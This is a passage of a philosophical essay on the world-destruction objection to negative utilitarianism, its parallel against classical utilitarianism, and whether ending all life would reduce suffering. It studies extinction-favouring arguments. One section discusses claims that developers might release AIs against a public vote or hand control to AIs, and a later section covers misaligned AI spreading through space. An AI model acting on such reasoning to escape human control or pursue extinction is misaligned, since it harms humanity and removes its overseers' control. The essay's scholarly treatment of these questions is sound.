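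Weak negative utilitarians can say that the ruler should spare a world with enough happiness in its future. According to Ord, they must then oppose some trades that would make everyone better off. Vinding thinks they can avoid this by measuring happiness and suffering by how intense each feels. They can then say that suffering is worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good. On this view, a trade that gives someone more happiness than suffering may not make that person better off, so there is nothing odd about opposing it.

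Vinding's answer seems to work, but it makes the weak view harder to tell apart from classical utilitarianism with a gloomier theory of what is good for people. It also gives the ruler no reason to object to killing as such, so he should still use the weapon if the future looks bad enough.

Fricke tries letting happiness make up for suffering within a life but not between lives. In his example, the first person's happiness minus suffering is −3 in World 1, −2 in World 2 and −4 in World 3. The second person's balance is positive in all three worlds, so it doesn't affect the ranking. World 2 is therefore best on this view, whereas the classical utilitarian preferred World 3 and the absolute negative utilitarian preferred World 1.

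Under this theory, people who find their lives worth living are no longer better off dead. But as Fricke points out, the theory still requires sacrificing any number of happy beings if that is the only way to make a tormented life even slightly easier. Some people on Earth surely find their lives a torment, so the ruler would have to use the weapon. Fricke doesn't find this position completely absurd, but he thinks few people would accept it.

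The lexical threshold view has a similar problem. It would not favour destroying a paradise whose only flaw is a pinprick, but it may favour destroying the actual world, which contains torture. Ord mainly objects that the view implies a strange jump somewhere between a pinprick and agony. Vinding replies that Ord assumes value comes in real numbers that add up, which a defender of the view would deny. So the view may well be coherent, but the ruler's decision depends on whether there are good reasons to believe it and whether it would then favour extinction.

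### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold view about whole lives from five principles that many people would find plausible. The view implies that some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them makes things worse, no matter how many wonderful lives are added with it. Mogensen wants to know what someone who rejects this view would have to believe instead. He doesn't claim that the view is true.

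Three of his principles are about comparing populations:

- Completeness: for any two populations, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if one population is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Separability: when we compare two options, people who are unaffected by the choice make no difference to which is better.

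The other two are about bad lives. Mogensen uses "lousy" for a life that is almost, but not quite, worth living.

- Torture is worse: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- Bad lives can outweigh good ones: for any group of good lives, adding them makes things worse if enough lives not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only lousy.

Mogensen first uses the principle that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones to show that even a single tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life was at least as good as 1,000 lousy lives. By separability, replacing each tortured life in a group with 1,000 lousy lives would never improve things. A million tortured lives would then be at least as good as a billion lousy ones, and any other number of tortured lives would be at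 least as good as 1,000 times as many lousy ones, which contradicts the principle.

Now take any population and any group of good lives. If we add the good lives along with enough lousy ones, things get worse. If we replace all those lousy lives with a single tortured life, things get worse again, because one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. With ">" meaning "is better than", the argument is:

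existing population > existing population + good lives + enough lousy lives > existing population + good lives + one tortured life

On this view, no number of good lives can make up for one tortured life. Since the future will almost certainly contain at least one, it would apparently be better if nobody were ever born again. Mogensen considers this the view's greatest drawback but sees two ways to reduce it. First, the threshold for such a life might be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever live one. Second, his conclusion only ranks populations, so it doesn't imply that anyone should cause extinction. We may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that have nothing to do with this ranking.

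Someone who still finds the conclusion unacceptable has to reject at least one of the principles.

| Principle rejected | What this commits one to |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | One population can be at least as good as another, and that one at least as good as a third, although the first isn't at least as good as the third |
| Separability | Whether it is good to create people may depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived |
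| Completeness | Some populations can't be ranked, and a large enough number of tortured lives still outweighs any number of good ones |
| Torture is worse | Ten billion lives of pure agony are better than some vast number of lousy lives, or the two can't be ranked |
| Bad lives can outweigh good ones | Some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones |

Mogensen can't take the first option seriously and thinks the second has major drawbacks. He finds it plausible that some populations can't be ranked, but doesn't think this helps much. He cites an estimate that there will be 10²⁸ future people in expectation. Even if it took ten billion tortured lives to outweigh all the good ones, one tortured life in every billion billion would be enough.

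Someone who denies that torture is always worse than a large number of lousy lives can accept, as classical utilitarians do, that enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Another option, which sounds more moderate, is to say that the two can't be ranked. Mogensen shows that if one keeps the other principles about bad lives and separability, this second option implies that instant extinction would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives in it, however happy everyone else was.

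The last option has awkward implications for animals. American farmers raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and in one study about 28% of such birds had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter. Mogensen thinks these chickens' lives might fall just short of being worth living. If so, someone who takes this option could say that the best human lives justify any number of chickens living like this. People drawn to suffering-focused views by factory farming are unlikely to welcome that. But if the chickens' lives are much worse than lousy, as Shields's score of −8 suggests, the option doesn't justify them.

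One can't dismiss the threshold view just by pointing to its implications for extinction, though this doesn't prove that the view is true. Every way of avoiding those implications has drawbacks.

Mogensen also asks whether the threshold view is plausible in its own right. In a story by Ursula K. Le Guin, the happiness of a city called Omelas depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Many readers sympathise with the few citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong the city does to the child by using her. He imagines instead that she lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but that rescuing her would destroy it. In that case, he doesn't find it obvious that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says his intuition about a similar example by William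 James stays the same when nobody is using the victim.

The altered story resembles Smart's example, except that the citizens lose their happiness instead of their lives. If careful philosophers disagree about it, intuitions about such cases are a weak basis for deciding whether there is a threshold.

### Adding rules against killing

All these revisions except Häyry's constraint still leave the ruler comparing outcomes. One can also keep the priority on suffering but deny that only outcomes matter. Ord wrote that he wouldn't argue against the utilitarian part of negative utilitarianism, only against the unequal weight it gives to happiness and suffering. Vinding points out that the duty to destroy the world doesn't follow from the unequal weight alone. For example, a doctor who puts relieving agony first but refuses to kill can reject step 1 without changing her mind about happiness.

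Vinding cites Mayerfeld and the philosopher Clark Wolf as examples of people who combine a priority on suffering with other values of this kind. Wolf thinks population policy should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation, and that creating happiness is good but not obligatory. On Vinding's reading, Wolf would still object to destroying existing happiness. *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, an essay on the EA Forum, applies the same distinction to people who deny that anything is good in itself. These people judge outcomes only by the amount of suffering, violence and other bad things in them, but they still need a separate view about how to act.

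Knutsson thinks that an empty world would be the best possible world, but he still holds that one should behave well, and he sees no need for a general theory to connect these two views. Some people accept a monstrous implication of their favourite theory because they think every theory has some. Knutsson replies that if all the theories are that bad, we needn't choose any of them.

Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* relies on character instead. He suggests that it is simply more ethical to have basic virtues than to lack them. He also thinks we might want to live in a society whose members are compassionate and good at reducing suffering. Someone with these virtues would presumably not kill everyone, though a list of virtues is less definite than a rule against killing.

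A rule against killing is enough to forbid using the weapon in Smart's example, since the weapon can't fail. Less reliable means also raise the question of what risks people may impose on others. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) considers this question for extinction, astronomical suffering, a future without anything positive in it, and personal disasters such as illness. He finds that some ways to reduce personal disasters create little risk, but that various measures to prevent extinction and ensure that the future contains positive value have moral problems. His analysis doesn't assume a particular moral theory, so readers can accept its reasoning without sharing his view of happiness. A rule against imposing risks would count against dangerous attempts to end the world and would also limit what people may do to save it.

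Rules like these answer Smart's argument by making it wrong for the ruler to use the weapon, for a reason that many people probably have in mind when they condemn him. But they don't defend negative utilitarianism, because anyone who accepts them has given up its criterion.

They also raise the question of whether the rule has exceptions. If enough suffering can override it, a ruler who expects astronomical suffering may still be allowed to kill everyone. If nothing can, he must refuse to kill one innocent person even to prevent the torture of billions. Anyone who believes in a rule against killing faces this choice, but someone who thinks nothing matters more than suffering may find it especially hard to accept a rule without exceptions.

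A rule against killing also doesn't settle what to do about deaths that nobody causes. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone painlessly, and the ruler can deflect it without sacrificing anything. If he does nothing, he doesn't kill anyone. To explain why he should deflect it, a suffering-focused view needs a further principle, such as a duty to rescue people who want to live. Vinding notes that someone who prioritizes suffering can also think it worthwhile to preserve the lives of existing people, either because those people help others or because they prefer to go on living. But someone can accept a rule against killing without accepting this, so a person who would never use the ruler's weapon might not try to prevent extinction from other causes.

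## The parallel argument against classical utilitarianism

Classical utilitarianism has no rule against killing either. It approves of killing everyone whenever that would produce more happiness minus suffering than anything else the killer could do. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson makes this point against philosophers who treat Smart's case as a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. He thinks that similar arguments against classical utilitarianism are at least as persuasive, and that anyone who prefers the classical theory needs some other reason.

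### Five cases

Knutsson describes five cases, two against negative utilitarianism and three against classical utilitarianism, which he calls "traditional utilitarianism". The first two generalise Smart's ruler and Pearce's paradise.

| Case | Theory it targets | What someone can do |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Negative | Painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth |
| Paradise with Suffering | Negative | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief |
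| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Classical | Painlessly kill everyone when the future would contain more suffering than happiness |
| Suboptimal Earth | Classical | Kill everyone and replace them with new beings, so that the total of happiness minus suffering becomes greater, perhaps only slightly |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Classical | Kill everyone in a paradise without any suffering and replace them with beings who have more happiness in total, perhaps only slightly more |

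In Traditional Utilitarian Elimination, the people alive today could all be happy, as long as the future is bad enough. The new beings in Suboptimal Earth could be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. They needn't live on Earth.

The idea behind the last two cases is older than Knutsson's paper. In 1984, the philosopher Dale Jamieson reported that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of the replacement argument, which says that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. In Jamieson's version the two outcomes are equally good, so the theory permits the killing but doesn't require it. The theory does require it in Knutsson's cases, because the replacements have greater total well-being. Knutsson notes that academic writers have barely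 mentioned the replacement argument since 1984, though they still cite the world destruction argument.

Tännsjö appears to have endorsed the world destruction argument in 2015. A year later, in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, he wrote warmly about humans being replaced by wiser and more peaceful beings with a greater appetite for life. He imagined genetically improved beings first and then artificial intelligences, until every light in the night sky was "a blissful robot". He asked why we wouldn't step down in favour of such beings. Knutsson points out that Tännsjö has not, to his knowledge, defended killing anyone to bring this about, and may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind. But if killing everyone brought about the same happy beings sooner, without extra suffering or risk, a classical utilitarian would have to prefer it.

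### A worked example

Suppose again that the future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering. This time, the ruler can also kill everyone painlessly and replace them.

| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives on | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| The ruler kills and replaces everyone | 2,000 | 1,099 | 901 |
| The ruler kills everyone and replaces nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

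A classical utilitarian ruler must kill and replace everyone for a gain of one unit, even though this results in almost eleven times as much suffering. For a negative utilitarian, replacement is the worst of the three options. If the only choices were to replace people or leave them alone, a negative utilitarian ruler would have to leave them alone. But he can also kill them without replacing them, and negative utilitarianism requires him to do so.

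A weak negative utilitarian may reject both kinds of killing. Replacement adds 1,000 units of happiness and 999 of suffering, so she favours it over letting people live only if she counts suffering less than about 1.001 times as much as happiness. She favours killing without replacement only if she counts suffering more than 10 times as much. If she counts it two or three times as much, she lets everyone live. But if the new beings had 2,000 units of happiness and only 100 of suffering, she too would have to replace everyone.

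Suboptimal Paradise is also a problem for negative utilitarians. Nobody suffers before or after the replacement, so an absolute negative utilitarian must consider the killing permissible. A lexical negative utilitarian breaks ties by happiness, and so must carry out the killing, just as a classical utilitarian must.

### Is it worse to kill for happiness?

Knutsson finds killing everyone harder for a classical utilitarian to defend than for a negative utilitarian. The negative utilitarian can call it the lesser evil because it leaves less suffering, but the classical utilitarian can't give that reason in the worked example, where her choice adds 999 units of suffering. She can reply that losing so much future happiness would be a greater evil, but Knutsson doesn't think creating happier beings justifies such a serious act.

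Smaller cases seem to support him. Many people would at least consider killing one person to save several others from torture, but hardly anyone would consider killing a contented man so that a slightly happier one could be born. Caviola and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to create a new world with even a few unhappy people in it, which seems to support him too.

On the other hand, replacement leaves new beings in the world, and if they carried on our science and art, less of the human progress that mattered to Coleman and colleagues' participants would be lost than in Smart's case. A classical utilitarian can also say that she counts the happiness her victims lose and kills them only for a greater total, whereas an absolute negative utilitarian gives that happiness no weight. People who object mainly to the reason for the killing will probably agree with Knutsson, but those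 who object mainly to the end of everything may find Smart's case worse.

A classical utilitarian might also distrust intuitions about replacement, because nobody can really imagine how many new beings there would be or how happy they would be. In his appendix on intuitions, Knutsson replies that nobody can grasp the full extent of future suffering either. One can also describe both kinds of case with fewer beings and ordinary levels of happiness and suffering.

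### Which theory approves more often?

Another defence of classical utilitarianism is that it justifies killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson answers that neither theory always justifies it, and that "fewer" is unclear until someone explains how to count possible situations.

That reply is fair for all possible situations taken together, but some comparisons don't require counting. Suppose the ruler can only kill everyone painlessly, without replacement, or leave them alone. The classical utilitarian approves of the killing only if future suffering would at least equal future happiness. The negative utilitarian approves in all those cases, and also when happiness would far exceed suffering. So classical utilitarianism does better if we consider only cases like Smart's.

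If the ruler can only replace people or leave them alone, neither theory is always the safer one. Only the classical utilitarian approves of the replacement in the worked example, but only the negative utilitarian would approve if the new beings had 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Knutsson thinks real situations in which killing everyone is the best option are about equally likely on either theory, but he doesn't claim to have settled this.

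### Replies to the parallel

Published replies from defenders of classical utilitarianism seem to be rare. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts much of Knutsson's point in his 2022 draft *Against Negative Utilitarianism*. He grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and that these objections "have little force" in a comparison of the two. He therefore looks for new objections that apply only to negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* claims that these also have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and that the counterparts are worse.

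A commenter in a 2019 EA Forum discussion, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, thought that contractarian objections to replacement, which appeal to terms that people could agree to live by, greatly outweigh the utilitarian case for it. The commenter added that, with billions of galaxies available, it would be "ludicrously monomaniacal" not to leave one for existing beings. This is a sensible way to decide what to do, but the contractarian objections go beyond classical utilitarianism, and a negative utilitarian could give them just as much weight. Leaving people a galaxy also doesn't help in the worked example, because the ruler there can reach 901 only by killing everyone.

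Knutsson's parallel has no force against someone who rejects both theories, such as a doctor who believes that both conflict with a duty not to kill. Knutsson extends the parallel to some other theories, such as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. He also applies it to a mixed theory that values happiness, beauty and courage, since that theory might imply that a courageous person should replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one. But none of these theories contains a firm rule against killing, so the parallel matters most to people who already find consequentialism attractive and are deciding which version to accept.

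### Risk aversion and extinction

In Knutsson's argument, a classical utilitarian would kill everyone either to replace them or because the future would otherwise be bad overall. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes someone who expects the future to be good, counts happiness and suffering equally, and still has reason to favour extinction. He addresses longtermists, who think securing a long and good future is among the most urgent priorities.

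Pettigrew argues that utilitarianism ranks outcomes but doesn't settle how to choose when we don't know which outcome will follow. Longtermists usually weight each outcome by its probability and maximise the expected total. Pettigrew thinks a person may also be risk-averse, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best. He uses a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which the weight of an outcome is:

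r(probability of an outcome at least this good) − r(probability of a better outcome)

The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the weights are the probabilities. If r(x) = x^1.5, she is moderately risk-averse and would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird, with a 50% chance of seeing none, about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

The table lists Pettigrew's four possible futures and the weight this person would give each. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

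| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

With ordinary probabilities, the happy future adds 100 trillion units to the expected total and the miserable one subtracts 1 trillion, so survival looks far better than extinction. With the risk-averse weights, the happy future adds only about 0.3 trillion, the middling futures add another 0.1 trillion, and the miserable one subtracts 1.5 trillion. The total is about minus 1.1 trillion, which is worse than extinction's value of close to zero. Pettigrew concludes that this person should support an imaginary charity working towards a peaceful, painless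 end to humanity. The same reasoning implies that she should use the weapon of Smart's ruler if she had it.

Pettigrew also argues that people who enjoy risk should choose the same way. Suppose the leader of eight climbers roped together has to decide whether to go on. She can't consult the others, a fall would badly injure everyone, and three of the eight are cautious enough to prefer turning back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people deciding for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. This matters for decisions about extinction because extinction affects everyone and most people are risk-averse. Mogensen (2024) describes this as an argument that pushes total utilitarians towards favouring premature extinction. Pettigrew doesn't commit to a conclusion, and expects many readers to reject the longtermist's values or consequentialism instead.

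Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute every step. They suggest that the climber should turn back because the others haven't consented to a serious risk of harm, a reason that doesn't require her to adopt their attitude to risk. Consent also explains why a doctor may perform a promising but risky procedure on a patient who agrees to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is.

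Future people's attitudes to risk are even harder to take into account, because our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who will certainly be satisfied but will grow up to love risk. If she has the cautious child, then by that child's attitude to risk, she should have waited. If she waits, then by the other child's attitude, she should have taken the gamble.

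These two objections don't apply to someone who is risk-averse herself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply to her that extinction is not necessarily the best way to avoid a miserable future. She could oppose permanent totalitarianism or factory farming instead. If two actions reduce the risk of a miserable future equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that extinction could come about voluntarily, and violent attempts to hasten it might make a miserable future more likely.

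Pettigrew's own calculations show that his result is sensitive to some of his assumptions. If art, science and similar goods made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the person in his example would favour survival. She would also favour it if both the pro-extinction charity and a rival working for survival put enough effort into improving whatever future there is. These changes would have to be larger for more cautious people to favour survival.

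But an argument about the best way to prevent misery doesn't help with Smart's ruler, whose weapon can't fail. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that, for all they have said, extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but they deny that we are in that situation. A risk-averse utilitarian who accepts Pettigrew's numbers therefore has the same problem with the ruler as a negative utilitarian, even though she gives suffering no extra weight when she ranks outcomes.

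### The same suspicion about AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, directs this kind of suspicion at real people. It argues that a large fraction of AI developers are utilitarians or lean that way, and that this endangers humanity. If AIs turn out to be sentient and get more pleasure than humans from the same resources, it says, total utilitarianism might require us to give them everything. The commentary thus treats something like Suboptimal Earth as a real prospect.

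It cites the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who describe a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the rest. According to the commentary, this shows that utilitarians would choose the AIs if they couldn't have both. But the compromise could also show that utilitarians are willing to give up some happiness to protect humans.

The commentary also relies on one researcher's estimates. Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley thinks about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than us, and about 5% because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. The first group needn't be utilitarians, since someone could expect AIs to be more honest or less cruel than people without thinking that only happiness and suffering matter.

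The evidence about particular people is weaker still. Much of it consists of ties between senior staff at the AI company Anthropic and effective altruism, including a shared house and two marriages. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

Its more serious claim is that classical utilitarians could be dangerous anyway. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control. A utilitarian who expects AIs to make better decisions might release them regardless, accepting some risk of extinction for a chance at an enormous amount of happiness. Classical utilitarianism would support this if the expected gain were large enough. But failure could also prevent vast amounts of happiness or create vast suffering, so Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best by classical utilitarian standards.

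A commentary in AI Frontiers calls utilitarian influence on AI development an insider threat and suggests that the US government might eventually block it. To do that, officials would have to judge employees by their moral theories, which are a poor guide to the risks they would impose on others. Their public recommendations are better evidence. The commentary cites Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are likelier than humans to answer moral questions correctly. People can examine and reject that proposal, and it is better evidence of what he would support than his view of a hypothetical replacement case. Similarly, negative utilitarians' answers to Smart's case are weak evidence of what they would do without the weapon it imagines.

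## Whether trying to end all life would reduce suffering

Nobody has a weapon like the one Smart imagined, and a negative utilitarian can reply that a real attempt to end all life would probably increase suffering. If she is right, she can accept the criterion in step 1 and still agree with everyone else that nobody should try. But her reply depends on empirical facts, some of which are hard to establish.

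Suppose there will be 100 units of suffering if nobody tries to end all life. A successful attempt would reduce this to zero, but a failed one would raise it to 120. If attempts fail 90% of the time, the expected suffering from trying is 0.9 × 120 = 108 units, so negative utilitarianism implies that doing nothing is better. If they fail half the time, it is 60 units, so the theory implies that trying is better. At a failure rate of about 83%, the expected suffering is the same either way.

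The same test applies to less obvious kinds of failure, such as an attempt that kills everyone on Earth but leaves the rest of the universe to another species. Let p be the chance that suffering continues anyway, and let x be the ratio of that suffering to the suffering that would have occurred without the attempt. The attempt increases expected suffering only if p × x exceeds 1. Nobody knows either number, but most of the practical considerations people have raised affect estimates of p or x.

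### Survivors and recovery

A catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people and destroys their societies is much more likely than one that kills everybody. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that such catastrophes matter even to someone who cares only about the very long run. Survivors competing for scarce resources might develop powerful technology carelessly, and their values might be worse than ours. Recent social progress has been unusually good by historical standards, and since we hardly understand why, we can't be confident it would resume. By their rough estimate, preventing such catastrophes does about half as much for the long-term future as preventing extinction.

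In 2018, Lukas Gloor, who has written for the institute now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, considered how civilisation might recover from a catastrophe, taking what he calls a downside-focused perspective, which in practice puts preventing very bad futures first. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by AI, he estimated a roughly 80% to 93% chance that a large catastrophe would delay space colonisation rather than prevent it. Survivors would still have domesticated crops, domesticated animals and metals that had already been mined, and their economies could grow slowly even without cheap fossil fuels. Unless the delay lasted millions of years, it would hardly change how much of the universe their descendants could eventually reach.

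On these figures, a catastrophe would probably replace one spacefaring civilisation with another, so its effect depends largely on whether the second would cause more suffering. For the catastrophe to increase expected suffering, the second would have to cause about 25% more than the first if p is 0.80, or about 8% more if p is 0.93. Gloor thought it more likely than not that things would be worse after a recovery, but he wasn't confident and didn't say how much worse. He also wrote that he knew less about extinction than about any other part of his analysis and was mostly deferring to other people. The range for p is therefore one author's judgement, and within it a catastrophe could either increase or reduce expected suffering.

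### Wild animals and the return of sentient life

An attempt might also kill all humans but leave other animals alive. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, an essay written for a challenge in criticising popular ideas, treats this separately from the extinction of all life on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human. Most of the smaller animals belong to species that have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die painfully after very short lives. The essay cites Michael Plant's argument that we know too little to say whether most wild animals have bad lives overall. This uncertainty matters less to an absolute negative utilitarian, who would count the animals' suffering even if their lives were good overall.

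Human extinction might make wild animal suffering worse. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, our main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitats. Knutsson points out that if we died out, there would be room for more of them, and nobody would be left to help them.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021, considers the possibility of helping wild animals one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive. But he doubts that people will help them even once it becomes convenient, because many environmentalists object to intervening in nature. Our descendants might also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it on computers. DiGiovanni supposes a one-in-a-million chance that this happens on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, human survival would then add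 one Earth's worth of wildlife, which would roughly cancel the benefit even if our descendants ended all wild animal suffering here.

Killing every sentient being on Earth would also eliminate wild animals, but perhaps only temporarily, because beings who suffer could evolve again. Knutsson cites Acton and Watkins, and also J. J. C. Smart, for this point. It makes an attempt less useful to a negative utilitarian without making it harmful. Suppose sentient life took 200 million years to return and Earth stayed habitable for 500 million. If the new animals fared no worse than the old ones would have, the attempt would still prevent two-fifths of future wild animal suffering.

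Even if life evolved again, Knutsson thinks a new species capable of space travel might not have time to evolve before Earth becomes uninhabitable. So the possibility that life would evolve again is a good reply to someone who assumes that suffering on Earth would end for good, but a weak reason to think that there would be more suffering.

### The only beings who could help

As far as we know, humans are the only beings who could deliberately set out to reduce suffering on a large scale. Knutsson mentions David Pearce's suggestion that our descendants might do so in other parts of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue more generally that, because people have repeatedly come to care about beings they used to ignore, our descendants may discover that the universe is already full of suffering they can relieve. Unless there is such suffering to relieve, someone who mainly wants to prevent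 bad things has little to gain from space colonisation and a lot to lose.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate of this benefit assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni accepts the rest of their calculation but allows a ratio of 10 to 1 at most. He expects that the agents who dominate the future will favour spreading life, so they may increase suffering even when they mean to help. With his ratio, human survival creates more suffering than it relieves. Neither ratio comes from data, so people who agree on the rest of the calculation can reach opposite conclusions by guessing different ratios.

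Extinction would also take away our descendants' chance to decide, with better information, that they shouldn't colonise space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this chance has some value, but not much, because people wise and coordinated enough to hold back would probably have colonised space fairly humanely anyway, whereas indifferent or malicious rulers wouldn't hold back. In their model, if the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, keeping the choice open adds only 0.07.

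### Other civilisations

If humans never leave Earth, another species may settle the same part of the universe, either one that evolves here after we are gone or one from another planet. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine someone called Ana, who expects human space colonisation to do more harm than good. They think she should expect another species to do even worse, because the values she would hold after careful reflection probably depend on human culture and the human brain. Another species would share fewer of these values, so even Ana has a reason to prevent human extinction.

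According to DiGiovanni, if human colonisation of space would be bad, then human extinction is worse only if x > 1/p, where p is the chance that others colonise space in our absence and x is how many times as bad as ours their colonisation would be. This rearranges the test from the start of the section. If p is 50%, their colonisation would have to be more than twice as bad as ours.

DiGiovanni doesn't think the evidence supports that. Humans, the only technological species we know of, have gradually extended moral concern to strangers and, to some extent, to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Other species might be better or worse. They would also start much later, by millions of years if they evolved on Earth and perhaps billions if they came from elsewhere, so they would reach less of the universe.

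A newer estimate suggests that p may be high. Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, concludes that if humanity never spread through space, other civilisations would take about 84% of the resources it would have used. If they caused more than about 1.2 times as much suffering as we would with the same resources, our extinction would increase total suffering. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché considers the hypothesis that other civilisations would produce about as much value as ours. If they also produced about as much suffering, our extinction would reduce the total by only about 16% of what we would have caused. Nobody has observed another civilisation, so both the 84% estimate and the assumption of similarity are highly speculative.

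Knutsson also describes an argument based on agents elsewhere in the universe. According to some theories of rational choice, a person should treat her own decision as evidence of what similar agents decide in similar situations. If she kills everyone on Earth because her values favour it, she should think it more likely that others are doing things she would find terrible. One decision is weak evidence, but in a large enough universe there may be so many such agents that their choices matter more to her than anything she could achieve here. The argument requires a controversial decision theory and a very large universe. Knutsson adds that it would give classical utilitarians just as much reason not to kill everyone.

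### Extinction through misaligned AI

Humans could also die out because of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Knutsson warns that an advanced AI might spread beyond Earth to gather resources for its goals and create vastly more sentient beings in the process. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it might create many digital minds as tools, without regard for their welfare. For a negative utilitarian who hopes that extinction would end suffering, this would be one of the worst ways for humans to die out. Gloor treats AI separately from other catastrophes because it would probably lead to space colonisation, whereas the others would set technology back.

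It is less clear how the result would compare with colonisation by humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that humans would be preferable on nearly all moral views. DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* raises the possibility of an AI that isn't conscious and ends all human and animal suffering, which some suffering-focused people might prefer to humans spreading suffering through the galaxy. But the AI would also have to avoid creating minds that suffer, and a misaligned AI would have no particular reason to do so.

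In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring*, Riché reaches a similar distinction through different reasoning, by working out what longtermists should do if little value is lost when humanity never spreads through space. Stopping misaligned AI from spreading would then matter more, while preventing other kinds of extinction would matter much less.

### Without humans, no space colonisation

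The best reason to think that extinction would reduce suffering is that it would prevent humans from colonising space. Gloor compares two kinds of future to show how much this could matter. Suppose that in 10% of possible futures, life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it does today, and in another 10%, space colonisation leads to astronomical suffering. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent less suffering than making the second kind one percentage point less likely. Even a mostly happy future could contain astronomical suffering, for instance if 99% of an astronomically large population thrived and 1% suffered terribly.

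If humans went extinct, they could not cause any of this. They might otherwise have relieved suffering elsewhere, but Gloor thinks this is unlikely because the universe looks empty. He concludes that downside-focused altruists have more to lose than to gain from space colonisation. He estimates that preventing all the large catastrophes he considered would make colonisation 10% to 20% more likely. He tentatively thinks the harm from this increase would outweigh the benefits of a more stable world with better values.

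Gloor therefore thinks that, on a purely downside-focused view, efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than AI are unpromising and possibly harmful. But he writes that downside-focused altruists shouldn't increase extinction risks and should look for more cooperative ways to make the future less bad.

His conclusion also doesn't apply to everyone who gives suffering extra weight. He guesses, very roughly, that a person's view becomes downside-focused once they weigh extreme suffering about 100 times as heavily as extreme happiness. A weak negative utilitarian who weighs it three times as heavily should then want humanity to survive.

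Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic about preventing extinction. They try to construct the moral view least favourable to it, held by someone who cares mainly about preventing bad things, has unusual values and is unlikely to change her mind on reflection. They conclude that even on this view, targeted efforts to prevent extinction are "somewhat unexciting or neutral" rather than bad. Their main reason is that such efforts often also prevent smaller catastrophes and promote peace and cooperation. DiGiovanni replies that anyone who wants peace and cooperation could promote them directly.

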